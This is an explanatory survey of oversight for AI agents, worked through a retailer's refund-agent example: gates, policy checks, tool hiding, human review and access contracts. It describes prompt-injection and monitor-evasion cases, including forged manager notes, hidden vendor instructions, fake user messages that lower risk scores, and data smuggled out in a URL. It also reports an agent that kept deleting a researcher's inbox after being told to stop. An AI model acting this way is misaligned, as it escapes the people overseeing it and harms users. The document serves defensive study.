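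Bhattarai and Vu argue that training the model to obey the policy can make attacks rarer but cannot rule them out, because the retailer's instructions and the customer's message reach the model as one stream of tokens, with no mark of origin that an outsider couldn't forge. A customer can write a paragraph that looks like a note from the manager. Databases had the same weakness in the 1990s, when attackers typed commands into web forms, and engineers fixed it by sending commands and data through separate channels. Bhattarai and Vu's theorem shows only that the chance of a successful attack is above zero, not how often a well-trained model would fail.

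They also set targets for a working gate. It should let through no forbidden actions, wrongly block fewer than 5 per cent of legitimate ones, reduce task success by less than 10 per cent, and usually decide within 50 milliseconds. They report no tests against these targets. The 5 per cent target is rather generous, since it would allow almost 500 wrongly blocked refunds a month at the retailer.

### Dividing control of the gate

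Whoever can edit a single policy file can permit anything. Guerin and Guerin (2026), in *KAIJU*, therefore divide the decision into four variables and give each to a different party. The last column applies them to the refund agent:

| Variable | What it settles | Who sets it | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which tools the agent may use | The deployer's policy | Order lookup, refunds, messages |
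| Intent | How much this task may change | Whoever starts the task | 0 for a nightly report, 1 for a customer's request |
| Impact | How much this call would change | The tool's author | 0 for a lookup, 1 for a refund up to $500, 2 for a larger one |
| Clearance | Whether this user may touch this resource | An outside service | Yes, if the order belongs to the customer |

A call to tool t with parameters p for user u goes ahead only if all three of these conditions hold:

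t ∈ S

I(t, p) ≤ min(n, k)

C(t, p, u) = allow

Here S is the scope, I the impact, n the intent level, k any lower cap that the policy puts on this tool, and C the clearance service's response. A $200 refund has an impact of 1, so it passes the second condition in a customer's conversation. If a malicious message leads the model to attempt the same refund during the nightly report, the gate blocks it because 1 is greater than 0. The gate also blocks any call to a tool outside the scope and any call for which the clearance service doesn't respond.

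Guerin and Guerin argue that this separation protects the gate as a whole when one variable is compromised. The protection is only partial, because a bad refund often breaks just one rule. If a fraudster takes over the clearance service, a $200 refund on somebody else's order meets every other condition and goes out. The remaining variables still block refunds above $500.

KAIJU also hides from the model why the gate blocked a call. A blocked call looks like any other failed call, so the model cannot find the limits of the policy by trial and error. Guerin and Guerin cite work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers broke all twelve defences they tried by adapting to each one. But the secrecy also means that if an honest customer mistypes an order number, the agent can't explain why the refund failed. OpenAI made the opposite choice for Codex, which is told of a refusal and may look for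 a safer way to continue.

The tests of KAIJU measured speed and task completion, and the gate added less than a millisecond per call. Guerin and Guerin did not test the gate against attacks or formally verify it. For general-purpose tools such as a command line, KAIJU estimates impact by matching patterns in the command, so a disguised command might get past the gate.

Permission to issue refunds also does not settle whether a particular refund should go out now. Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, give the example of an agent that may issue refunds up to a set amount. Ordinary access control cannot determine whether a given refund needs a manager's approval, or whether the company has suspended refunds for the season. Their framework, AgentBound, collects separate verdicts from the agent's delegated permissions, its owner's rules and the site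 where the action takes place. Each verdict is "permit", "review" or "deny", and the strictest one applies. A manager's approval can therefore settle a "review" but cannot overturn a "deny". The three authors, two of whom work at eBay, have not yet published any test results.

### Why mandatory conditions should not be averaged

AgentBound's rule lets one objection stop an action. A retailer might prefer to average its checks, since an average uses all the evidence. Suppose someone finds the order number of the coffee machine on a discarded box and asks for the $200:

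| Check | Score | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| The order exists and arrived | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| The claim is within thirty days | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| The amount is no more than the price | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| The damage report is plausible | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| The claimant is the customer | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.93 | |

If the retailer approves every refund with an average of at least 0.90, it pays a stranger. The first four checks provide plenty of information about the order but none about who is asking, so they cannot make up for the doubt about identity.

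Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. To reject every claim with an identity score below 0.90, even when the other four scores are perfect, the retailer would have to require an average of at least (4 + 0.90)/5 = 0.98. It would then refuse a customer who scores 0.95 on all five checks, even though they meet every minimum.

Zabolotnii (2026), in *Trust Is Not a Score*, proposes this rule instead:

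Permit = [next step = act] ∧ [g₁ = 1] ∧ [g₂ = 1] ∧ … ∧ [gₙ = 1]

Each g is a mandatory condition with the value 1 (passed), 0 (failed) or unknown, and the symbol ∧ means "and". The first bracket requires that the system's own plan has reached the point of acting. An unknown value blocks the action as a failure does, so if the identity service is down for an hour, about 14 refunds have to wait. Scores can help the retailer decide which claims to examine first, but a high score cannot waive a condition.

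Averages of this kind occur in practice. Zabolotnii found one in a vendor's introductory documentation. The method multiplies three probabilities by weights, adds the results and quarantines a message if the total reaches 0.6. A message that is 85 per cent likely to be asking for someone's password scores only 0.38 if nothing else about it looks suspicious, so it gets through.

Zabolotnii compared the two rules on 174 constructed cases in which a coding agent tries to change a file. The agent should have been blocked in 63 of them. With the vendor's weights and threshold, the weighted sum let 56 of those through, while the gate let none. After tuning, however, the weighted sum matched the gate on every case.

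Zabolotnii also proved when this happens. Suppose each warning signal is either 0 or 1, and each occurs alone in at least one case. The weighted sum then agrees with the gate in every case if and only if its threshold is no higher than the smallest weight. With weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25, a threshold of 0.25 lets any one signal stop the action, whereas at 0.6 no single signal can. The gate's advantage therefore comes from ruling out trade-offs between conditions, and a weighted sum that does the same works equally well.

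The gate's perfect score is weak evidence about new cases, because Zabolotnii had improved the checks after a first run on the same 174 cases. A model from OpenAI then wrote 124 new cases without seeing the code. The gate and the tuned sum each let through 35 of the 79 faulty changes. Some of these misses involved faults the checks weren't meant to catch, and two came from an error in the test setup. Without such cases, the gate still missed 16 of 62, or about a quarter. Neither rule can act on a fault that no check detects. If the retailer looks for duplicate claims only by order number, both rules will pass a second claim for the same machine under a different order number.

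Scores have another weakness when a model computes them from text an attacker can influence. Zabolotnii cites a research system in which a language model rated the danger of each tool call and paused any call that scored at least 3 out of 10. When testers added a fake message from the user, the average score for a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of the 30 runs the action scored too low to trigger a pause.

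### An argument from Rice's theorem

Some writers make a much stronger claim for gates, namely that judging an agent's behaviour must fail as a matter of mathematics. McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, builds this case on a theorem that Henry Rice proved in 1953. McCann works at Mashin, Inc., a company in this field, and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The argument runs as follows:

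1. Many agents write and run code in general-purpose languages such as Python, so they can produce any program at all.
2. Whether a program complies with a policy depends on what it does and not on how its code looks. Two programs that always behave identically either both comply or both break the policy.
3. Any policy worth having permits some programs and forbids others.
4. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide such a property for every program.
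5. Therefore no algorithm can decide, for every program an agent might write, whether it will break the policy.

To see why, suppose the retailer had a perfect checker that could tell whether any given program would ever issue a forbidden refund. For any program P, we could write a new program that first runs P in isolation, where P can't issue refunds, and then issues a forbidden refund. The new program breaks the policy exactly when P finishes, so the checker could tell whether any given program finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

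McCann makes the check easier by separating computation from action. A program can compute anything, but it cannot act. It can only produce a declaration such as Refund(4417, 200, "damaged"), which a separate boundary accepts or rejects. Because the declaration is a short piece of data, checking that 200 is no more than the price takes a fixed number of steps, however complicated the program is. In a companion paper, McCann gives machine-checked proofs that every action in one such design passes through the boundary.

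Rice's theorem is sound and does apply to arbitrary programs, but it does not show that monitoring fails, because a monitor seldom has to judge a whole program. McCann acknowledges that content filters avoid the undecidable question by checking outputs one at a time. A monitor that reads one refund request can always return an answer. That answer may be wrong because forged photographs look like real ones, but the theorem is not the cause of such errors.

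McCann also argues that nobody can define "harmful" or "private" exactly enough for a filter to be complete. This is a good reason to expect errors, but how many there are has to be measured. Rice's theorem also leaves room for a cautious checker that rejects every program it cannot prove safe. Such a checker would never pass an unsafe program, but it would reject some safe ones.

The theorem also requires programs of unlimited length and running time. McCann concedes that the question is decidable in principle for an agent with a bounded number of steps, but there are too many cases to check. An agent with 300 possible calls at each of ten steps has about 6 × 10²⁴ possible sequences. The obstacle for the refund agent is therefore the amount of computation, which clever methods can sometimes reduce.

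If a monitor covers 99 per cent of an agent's actions, it has a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of missing at least one of 100 independent actions. But most of the missed actions are harmless. At the retailer, the monitor would on average miss one of the month's 100 bad refunds, at a cost of $200. Incomplete coverage is more worrying for an agent that could delete a company's only customer database with one command.

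McCann's distinction between monitors and gates is partly a matter of definition, since a monitor that can block an action counts as a governance boundary. By that definition, Fayyazi and colleagues' system, which prevented many violations, was a gate, even though it relied on a statistical readout of the model's activations. It is more useful to distinguish exact rules from statistical judgements, and a gate can use either.

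### What an exact rule cannot judge

An exact rule reliably checks a narrow condition. Suppose the agent may email customers about their orders, and the gate confirms that the recipient's email address matches the one on the order. The email could still leak another customer's home address, because detecting the leak requires interpreting the text, which the gate does not do.

McCann's own example has the same difficulty. An agent's emails pass through a filter, so the agent hides confidential data in a web address and opens that address with its browsing tool. McCann proposes sending the browser's requests through the boundary too. The boundary would then have to determine whether a long string of characters at the end of a permitted website's address contained anything confidential.

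Bhattarai and Vu partly solve this by labelling data by its source. Anything that comes from a confidential record keeps its label, and the gate blocks labelled data from leaving the company without an explicit, logged release. The gate doesn't need to interpret the text, but it also blocks harmless messages that draw on confidential records, and Bhattarai and Vu do not claim that it fully cleans free text. It provides only what they call authorisation security, which prevents forbidden actions. They distinguish this from overall safety, which also covers harm from permitted actions.

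McCann acknowledges that a gate also enforces its policy when the policy is wrong. If the retailer shortens its return period from sixty days to thirty and nobody updates the gate, the gate will keep passing claims from day 31 to day 60. The facts it relies on can be wrong too. *Agenra* describes a case in which a corrupted directory supplies a wrong address and the gate, applying its policy correctly, permits a message to that address.

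This limits how much the gate can save the retailer. Suppose again that customers fool the agent with false stories in 70 of the 100 bad refunds, and that the agent ignores a rule it has read in the other 30. If the gate can check all of those rules against the order records, it stops the 30 and saves $6,000. The other 70 refunds still go through unless something in the records contradicts the customer's story, because "damaged" is a permitted reason whether or not the machine is broken.

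### Showing the agent fewer tools

The retailer can also keep the agent from proposing some actions at all. Security engineers follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each component only the powers its current task requires. An agent answering a question about a late parcel does not need the refund tool. If the tool is absent, a customer who hides "refund $200" in the message cannot get a refund that way.

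*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) turns this into a procedure that runs before every step. Each tool has a description of what it needs, what it produces and how risky it is. The software finds a route from the current situation to the goal and shows the agent only the tools for the next step. A risky tool stays hidden until the necessary authorisation is on record, such as a confirmed recipient for an email. *PolicyGuide* (2026) similarly blocks tools that change data until facts confirmed by other tools satisfy every prerequisite in the policy and the user has consented where the policy requires it.

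Iyer and Babu tested their method on a benchmark with about 100 simulated tools for email, files and calendars. Their first test agent was a simple program that obeyed every planted instruction if it could see the right tool. The agent completed all its legitimate tasks under each of these arrangements:

| Tools shown to the agent | Risky tools visible per step | Planted instructions that worked |
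|---|---|---|
| All of them | 26.00 | 100% |
| The ten best keyword matches | 2.66 | 100% |
| All that could run at that moment | 1.51 | 75% |
| Only those needed next | 0.20 | 25% |
| Needed next and, if risky, authorised | 0.18 | 0% |

They then repeated the last two arrangements with seven language models, including Claude Opus 4. The success rate of planted instructions fell from 25 per cent to zero for every model.

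The identical figures reflect the benchmark's design more than the models' behaviour. Iyer and Babu built a dangerous shortcut into 20 of the 80 tasks, or 25 per cent, and every model took the shortcut each time it was visible. Where the hosting service allowed it, the test software also forced the models to choose a tool at each step, and a filter that shows only the next useful tools may leave little else to choose. Iyer and Babu have not yet tested the method on attacks that other people designed.

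The attack success rate stays at zero only if attackers cannot forge the authorisation. It went back to 25 per cent when planted text could mark a recipient as confirmed. The retailer should therefore take "identity confirmed" from its login system and never from the conversation. Hiding tools also does not prevent the agent from misusing a tool it legitimately has, such as by refunding the right customer the wrong amount.

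The method can also block too much. It scores each route by its number of steps plus a penalty, λ, multiplied by the risk of its tools (0 for low, 1 for medium and 4 for high). Suppose the agent can settle a complaint with an immediate refund, which takes one high-risk step, or by arranging a repair, which takes four low-risk steps. The refund scores 1 + 4λ and the repair scores 4, so the software chooses the repair when λ is above 0.75. With a lower λ it chooses the refund, and the agent gets stuck if the authorisation is missing and no tool can supply it. In the benchmark, half of the tasks that needed a risky tool failed at λ = 0.5, and none failed at λ = 2.

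### Permission that changes during a task

A permission that was right when a task began can become wrong during it, most simply because a budget runs out. *TraceGrant* (2026) links each action to a current obligation, to evidence for its details and to the amount that remains. With such a ledger, the agent that splits a refund on a $150 order into $20 payments can make seven, but the gate refuses the eighth because only $10 is left. In *Agenra*, an approved attempt uses up its quota even if the tool then fails and nobody knows the outcome. This is a sensible guard against double payment, but it could leave an honest customer waiting for someone to correct the record.

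An agent's permissions may also need to change when conditions change. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) bases permissions on the evidence that an agent works well, and distinguishes between whether that evidence is valid and whether it applies to current conditions. A test of the refund agent in an ordinary month remains valid in January, but it may not apply when twice as many people are returning presents. The retailer could therefore limit each refund to $500 while the number of claims stays within the tested range, and to $50 when it does not.

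Shajari tested the idea on a simulated trading agent. In normal market conditions, the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000. When the market moved outside the conditions in which the agent had been evaluated, the limit fell to $1,000 and the agent could only propose practice orders. The agent regained its original permissions when the market returned to normal. Under a policy with more tolerance for risk, the agent could still place live orders of up to $5,000 after the same market change, so the permissions depend on the policy as well as the evidence. Changing a dashboard's colour theme correctly had no effect on the permissions.

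An approval can become outdated while an action waits in a queue. Shajari's system gives each set of permissions a version number, which increases whenever the permissions change, and records that number on every approval. Suppose the gate approves a $200 refund at 10:00 under version 7. At 10:05 the number of claims leaves the tested range, the limit drops to $50, and version 8 begins. When the refund reaches the front of the queue at 10:10, the versions don't match, so the gate rejects it and the agent has to apply again. Shajari tested this situation with a simulated broker, and the outdated order never reached it.

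These tests confirm that the software follows its design in one simulated field. The testers supplied the change in market conditions, so the software did not have to detect it, and detection may be the hardest part in practice. The gate also ran on the same machine as the agent's other software. With a real bank, the permissions could change between the gate's last check and the payment. To prevent a payment under outdated permissions, the payment system itself would have to compare the version numbers and pay in one indivisible step, which Shajari did not test.

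Zabolotnii's work suggests how a gate can fail without such a memory. The full set of rules produced the intended result in all 18 hand-written scenarios. A gate that checked only current conditions did so in 12, and one that accepted old approvals after circumstances had changed did so in 13. Zabolotnii wrote the scenarios to exercise these rules, so the results illustrate the kinds of error but don't show how common they are.

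A retailer that cannot change its payment system can use permissions that expire. In AgentBound, the owner grants a long-term permission that cannot pay for anything on its own. At the start of each work cycle, the software uses this permission to issue a short-lived one under the owner's latest rules. If each short-lived permission lasts fifteen minutes, a rule change reaches the refund agent within that time. At its average rate, the agent issues at most three or four refunds under the old rules.

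## Putting a person at the point of decision

A gate can confirm that an order is twelve days old, but the order record can't show whether the coffee machine arrived broken. When the facts on file don't settle a claim, the gate can hold the refund and refer the claim to a person. The retailer has to decide how often to do this, what to show the person, and what happens to the refund if nobody responds.

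### Approving, watching and setting limits

A clerk overseeing an AI agent that issues refunds can approve each refund before it goes out, watch the agent work and step in when something looks wrong, or set limits beforehand and review the results later. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, treat approval as a different kind of role from the other two. The approver is part of the process that produces the output, because nothing happens without them, and a clerk who approves everything out of habit adds a step without providing oversight. Someone who watches or reviews stands outside the process and can correct it.

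Each arrangement suits different work:

| The person's part | Speed | Stakes | Number of decisions | At the retailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | The action can wait for minutes or hours | High, or impossible to reverse | A few a day | Refunds above $500 |
| Watches and steps in | Slow enough for a person to react | High, and stopping midway is safe | One or two agents at a time | The first day after a model update |
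| Sets limits, reviews later | Any | Low for each action, or reversible | Thousands | Ordinary refunds |

Approving all 10,000 refunds at half a minute each would take about 83 hours a month, mostly on claims nobody doubts. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes software that reduces this load by blocking actions on a forbidden list, allowing those on a low-risk list, and asking a person about the rest. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, likewise suggests extra confirmation for actions that are hard to reverse. The refund agent might therefore need approval to send an email containing a home address, but not to issue a $20 refund.

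Many companies still limit how long their agents run without human intervention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68 per cent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened.

### Monitor, assess, decide, intervene

*Keeping an Eye on AI* describes the overseer's work as a loop. The overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do and intervenes, then monitors the effect.

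In the framework's radiology example, an AI tool checks head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspicious regions and gives a probability. A radiologist monitors these outputs and notices that one is wrong. The radiologist judges that the error endangers the patient, decides to override the tool, and changes the report.

A slower loop deals with repeated errors. A clinical safety officer looks for patterns across many scans and considers their effects, such as unnecessary treatment. A governance committee can then restrict the tool to certain patient groups, or the clinical lead can suspend it for the affected conditions and report the fault to the vendor. The radiologist can correct a single report but can't retrain the tool, so the slower loop depends on radiologists reporting the errors they notice.

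Monitoring succeeds only if the relevant information reaches the overseer, and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. Intervening also requires that the overseer be capable and the intervention feasible. A capable overseer needs an accurate picture of the situation and coordination with other overseers, in addition to the permission, expertise and willingness already mentioned. An intervention is feasible if it is available and would address the risk in the circumstances. Feasibility depends on effort, cost, urgency and the harm that the intervention might do.

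If a radiologist spots a missed bleed after the patient has gone home, someone has to call the patient back as well as change the report. Coordination can fail even when everyone has the necessary authority. The framework's designers applied it to hiring and found that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

The framework's most demanding standard is that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. By that standard, a clerk who stops ten bad refunds but refuses a hundred honest customers may have made things worse.

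### Acting before and after the agent

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that watching an agent closely defeats the purpose of having one. Its example is an agent that handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. If she reviews every reply, she loses the time the agent was supposed to save. If she looks only at overall figures, she may miss what matters to her. Over a week, the agent might decline many meetings, each for a sensible reason. Most of them might be with students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice, but she couldn't see that pattern from any single refusal.

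The paper therefore proposes that she do most of her work before and after the agent acts. Beforehand, she writes down the agent's purposes, its permissions, the considerations that should guide it when no rule covers a case, and when it must return control to her. Afterwards, she checks whole sequences of actions against this document and revises the document. In the example, she would add that supervision requests take priority over routine meetings.

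This is a strong argument against having a person approve every action, but a weaker one against having a person watch, because watching doesn't delay the agent. The paper responds that attention drifts during long monitoring and that people get used to anomalies.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that someone must assess an agent's actions while it runs, so that they can intervene. People use agents because agents can act without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. Reviewing finished outputs also misses errors, and some actions are hard or impossible to reverse. For example, if the research group's agent sends an unpublished manuscript to the wrong person on Tuesday, the group can't undo that when it reviews the agent's work on Friday.

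*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* presents its method as a complement to live intervention, so the two positions are closer than they look. A reasonable test for when to return control to a human is whether the action would be hard to undo. Later review is enough for a declined meeting that she can still reschedule, but sending an unpublished manuscript outside the group should wait for her approval.

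Live intervention also needs a working way to stop the agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. A switch that cut off the agent's access to the mailbox would not have depended on the agent obeying her.

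The developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) rarely monitored their agents in real time. They relied on rough cues, such as an unusually long run, and checked the work afterwards. A company that depends on live intervention should find out whether anyone is monitoring its agents as they run.

### When people write the rules

Yan tested whether people supervise an agent better if they set rules beforehand. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond those tasks.

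One group approved or refused every action. A second group decided only on the ten actions that a model had referred to them, which included all seven excessive ones. The third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

People who were asked about every action approved 40.3 per cent of the excessive ones. The group with rules blocked a smaller share of excessive actions, by about 20 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the agent then asked about an excessive action, they approved it 66.8 per cent of the time. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a person's explicit approval.

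Rules reduced prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but the total time, including writing the rules, was not reliably shorter. Participants felt equally in control under all three arrangements, so their sense of control did not indicate how well they had supervised the agent.

The result doesn't refute the case for acting before and after. Participants set their rules once and had no chance to review the day and revise them. The categories were also broad. "Spending money" covered both the ride to the airport, which the task required, and the lounge pass, so a firm "never" would have blocked the ride too. A narrower rule, such as "never refund more than the price of the order", settles more cases in advance. Yan also recruited extra participants only for the group with rules, so the comparison wasn't fully random.

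### What the reviewer sees

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless by themselves. In one example, a user wants to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the problem isn't visible in the request.

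Eighty volunteers each judged six safe and six unsafe requests, using one of four displays:

| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

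Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference from the full log could range from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more.

If the refund clerks performed as these volunteers did on the monitor's 1,080 monthly flags, of which 90 are correct, they would stop about 40 bad refunds and refuse about 83 good ones with the short description. With the consequence display, they would stop 68 and refuse 140. The consequence display would save roughly $5,500 more but turn away almost 60 more honest customers, so it is worth using only if each wrongful refusal costs the retailer less than about $96. Letting customers appeal would reduce that cost.

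The clerks might well do worse than the volunteers. Half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, whereas only one in twelve of the retailer's flags is correct. People who rarely find a real problem may stop looking carefully. The volunteers also made only twelve decisions each, too few to show the effects of a month's routine.

A display can make people more confident without improving their judgement. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new way of showing an agent's requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

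In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced faults. Participants readily recognised faulty work when a test visibly failed. When the fault was silent, they often missed it and remained highly confident, in many cases because they had made only generic checks. A refund based on a forged receipt is a silent fault, so the clerk needs a specific check, such as comparing the receipt number with the shop's own records.

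Too many prompts can lead people to stop checking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without making its effect on the files clear. All the reports involve damage, so they don't show how often such habits lead to it.

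### What the work does to the reviewer

In the three-month study by Faas and colleagues, eight university tutors reviewed conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, and each tutor had to give feedback on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the workload manageable but called the task boring, tiring and repetitive.

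They also couldn't tell whether their feedback had any effect. The researchers used it to change the assistant only once, in the ninth week. Some tutors noticed that they were criticising in one conversation what they had wanted in another, because nobody had told them exactly how the assistant should behave. The work became more pleasant when new features let them choose which conversations to read and share interesting ones with colleagues, but they still doubted whether it had any effect.

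The study covered only eight tutors on one course, and it examined their experience of the work rather than how many faults they caught. Still, no screen design can supply the missing standard. If two clerks disagree about whether a blurred photograph is enough evidence, a manager has to decide and write the answer down. The retailer should also tell clerks which of their cancellations turned out to be right.

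In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) report a different difficulty from workshops with twelve experienced graders. An AI had marked 82 exam answers, and the graders had 20 minutes to check its work, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing the result with the AI's, which they found inefficient and frustrating.

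On reflection, the graders preferred to focus on answers with full marks or none, unusual answers, and cases where the AI's marking would cause a student to fail. When they designed their own screens, two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each test because it would encourage people to mark everything again. The workshops didn't measure how many errors each approach caught. A refund clerk could also end up reinvestigating every claim from the beginning, so the screen should highlight the fact in doubt.

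Over time, reviewers may lose the skill they need. Mitchell and colleagues revive Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to take over. A clerk who has spent two years only checking the agent's decisions may struggle to judge a difficult claim alone. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people through the work, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their expertise. The retailer could have each clerk decide some claims without seeing the agent's answer.

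Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If a developer trains the agent on approvals that tired clerks gave without reading, the agent learns to treat those decisions as good.

### The workload for the refund team

At three minutes each, the 1,080 flags take 3,240 minutes, or 54 hours a month. If the number of flags doubles and the staff hours stay the same, then

time per flag = 54 × 60 / 2,160 = 1.5 minutes

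If the increase comes entirely from false alarms, perhaps after a model update, one in every 24 flagged refunds is bad instead of one in 12, and the clerks have half as long to recognise it.

They could respond in several ways. Suppose a clerk recognises 80 per cent of the bad refunds at three minutes each and 60 per cent at a minute and a half:

| Response | Staff hours | Bad refunds stopped, out of 90 flagged |
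|---|---|---|
| Read every flag in half the time | 54 | 54 |
| Read a random half at the old pace | 54 | 36 |
| Read the half with the highest monitor scores, if it contains 80 of the 90 | 54 | 64 |
| Double the staff hours | 108 | 72 |

If the monitor ranks cases well, reading the highest-scoring half is the best use of the existing hours. Doubling the hours stops 18 more bad refunds than skimming everything, worth $3,600, so it pays for itself if a clerk's time costs less than about $67 an hour. It stops only eight more than reading the highest-scoring half, so by that comparison the clerk's time must cost less than about $30 an hour.

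These recognition rates are invented, and the retailer should measure its own by mixing known bad claims into the clerks' queue. None of the experiments above isolates the effect of time pressure, although people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked less when in a hurry.

The choice of agent also affects the reviewers' workload. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed people to review 39.2 per cent of its cases and the other 29.6 per cent. On 10,000 refunds, that difference would mean 960 more reviews, or 48 hours at three minutes each.

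The 54 hours also cover only reading time. The agent works around the clock, and 1,080 flags spread evenly over a 30-day month arrive one every 40 minutes. A single clerk working 20 eight-hour shifts has far more time than the reading requires, but is absent for more than three-quarters of the month. If each flagged refund were held for one hour, roughly three-quarters of them would go out before the clerk could act.

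Having someone on duty at all times would take 720 staff hours a month. It would be cheaper to keep each flagged refund on hold until someone has read it, even after the hour runs out. The 8,920 unflagged refunds would go out as before, but some of the 990 honest customers with flagged claims would have to wait until Monday.

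## Who holds each point: developer, deployer, auditor and state

The retailer can keep a flagged refund on hold until Monday because it runs the payment software. It can't read the activations behind that refund, because the developer runs the model. The people who could stop a mistake and the people who could explain it often work for different organisations:

| Who | What they can read | What they can change | What they need from others |
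|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, weights, activations, chains of thought and, where its terms allow, customers' requests | Training, release, safeguards, withdrawal for every customer | The order and payment records that show whether a refund was proper |
| Retailer that rents the model | Inputs, replies, tool calls, its own payment log | Instructions, tools, the gate, payments on hold | Anything from inside the model, and news of updates |
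| Auditor | Whatever the developer or a law opens to it | Nothing directly | Access, and someone to act on its findings |
| State | Reports, audits and test results | Legal duties, fines, licences | Developers' information, and their engineers to repair a model |

The developer has the widest power, but that power is too broad for deciding a single refund. The developer can withhold a model from everyone, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but it has no record of whether the coffee machine was broken. The retailer can cancel that one payment but can't change the model that proposed it. If the retailer runs a model with published weights itself, it gains access to the weights and activations, but not the training data, and has to maintain the safeguards that a developer would otherwise run.

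### What a retailer can reach in a rented model

Lim (2026), in *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax*, divides access into four layers: data, model, infrastructure and interaction. A company that rents a model usually controls its own data but can't inspect the training data, and it has no access to weights or activations. The vendor may promise to keep the company's data in a particular country, but the vendor still operates the servers. The company has the most access at the interaction layer, where it can often log inputs, outputs and tool calls, although vendors rarely provide the model's internal traces.

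Lim says a company has access to a layer only if it can observe or act there without relying on the vendor's continued goodwill. By this definition, the company lacks access to the refund agent's chain of thought if the developer shows it today but may hide it next month.

Without access to the model's activations, the retailer can't use a readout like the one Fayyazi and colleagues built. It can still use a monitor that reads inputs and outputs, if the logs are complete and the monitor runs outside the model. The retailer can also send the same request several times and compare the answers, but this takes time and money, and an update between runs makes the comparison invalid.

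The way the retailer connects its tools determines whether it has its own gate. If every tool call passes through the retailer's server, the retailer can refuse any of them. If the retailer lets the developer's platform call the payment service directly, the retailer may learn of a refund only from the log, and its monitor becomes what Lim calls an audit mechanism. In Lim's simulation of payment disputes, complete logs helped a deployer understand what had happened, and a check before execution helped it stop risky actions.

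### What a contract can add

The retailer can bargain for some of the missing access, starting with complete logs, because no monitor can flag a refund that isn't in them. The logs should cover every request, reply and tool call, in a form that reveals later tampering.

A fixed model version keeps the retailer's tests and monitoring thresholds valid for longer. Notice of updates lets the retailer test the new version before customers use it, if the old one stays available during testing. In the earlier example, a harmful update cost about $1,333 a day and would go unnoticed for 1.75 days on average, so advance notice of one such update is worth about $2,300.

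Lim gives a name, "sovereignty discount cost", to what a company spends or gives up to make up for missing access:

realised control tax = instrumented-control cost + sovereignty discount cost

The control tax is the whole cost of adding control to an AI system, and the instrumented-control cost is what that tax would be with full access. Suppose the retailer could monitor activations for $200 a month if it ran the model itself. Because it rents the model, it pays $900 for a text monitor and $300 for fuller logs. Its realised control tax is $1,200, and the $1,000 difference is the discount cost. Lost usefulness also counts. If the retailer decides that it can't safely let the agent issue refunds above $100, clerks have to handle them. With 1,500 such refunds a month at three minutes each, that takes 75 hours.

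A deployer cannot buy some kinds of access at any price. Few developers, for example, would let a retailer inspect their training data. A contract might provide for escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the weights and releases it under agreed conditions, but a retailer that handles 10,000 refunds a month is unlikely to have the bargaining power to secure that term.

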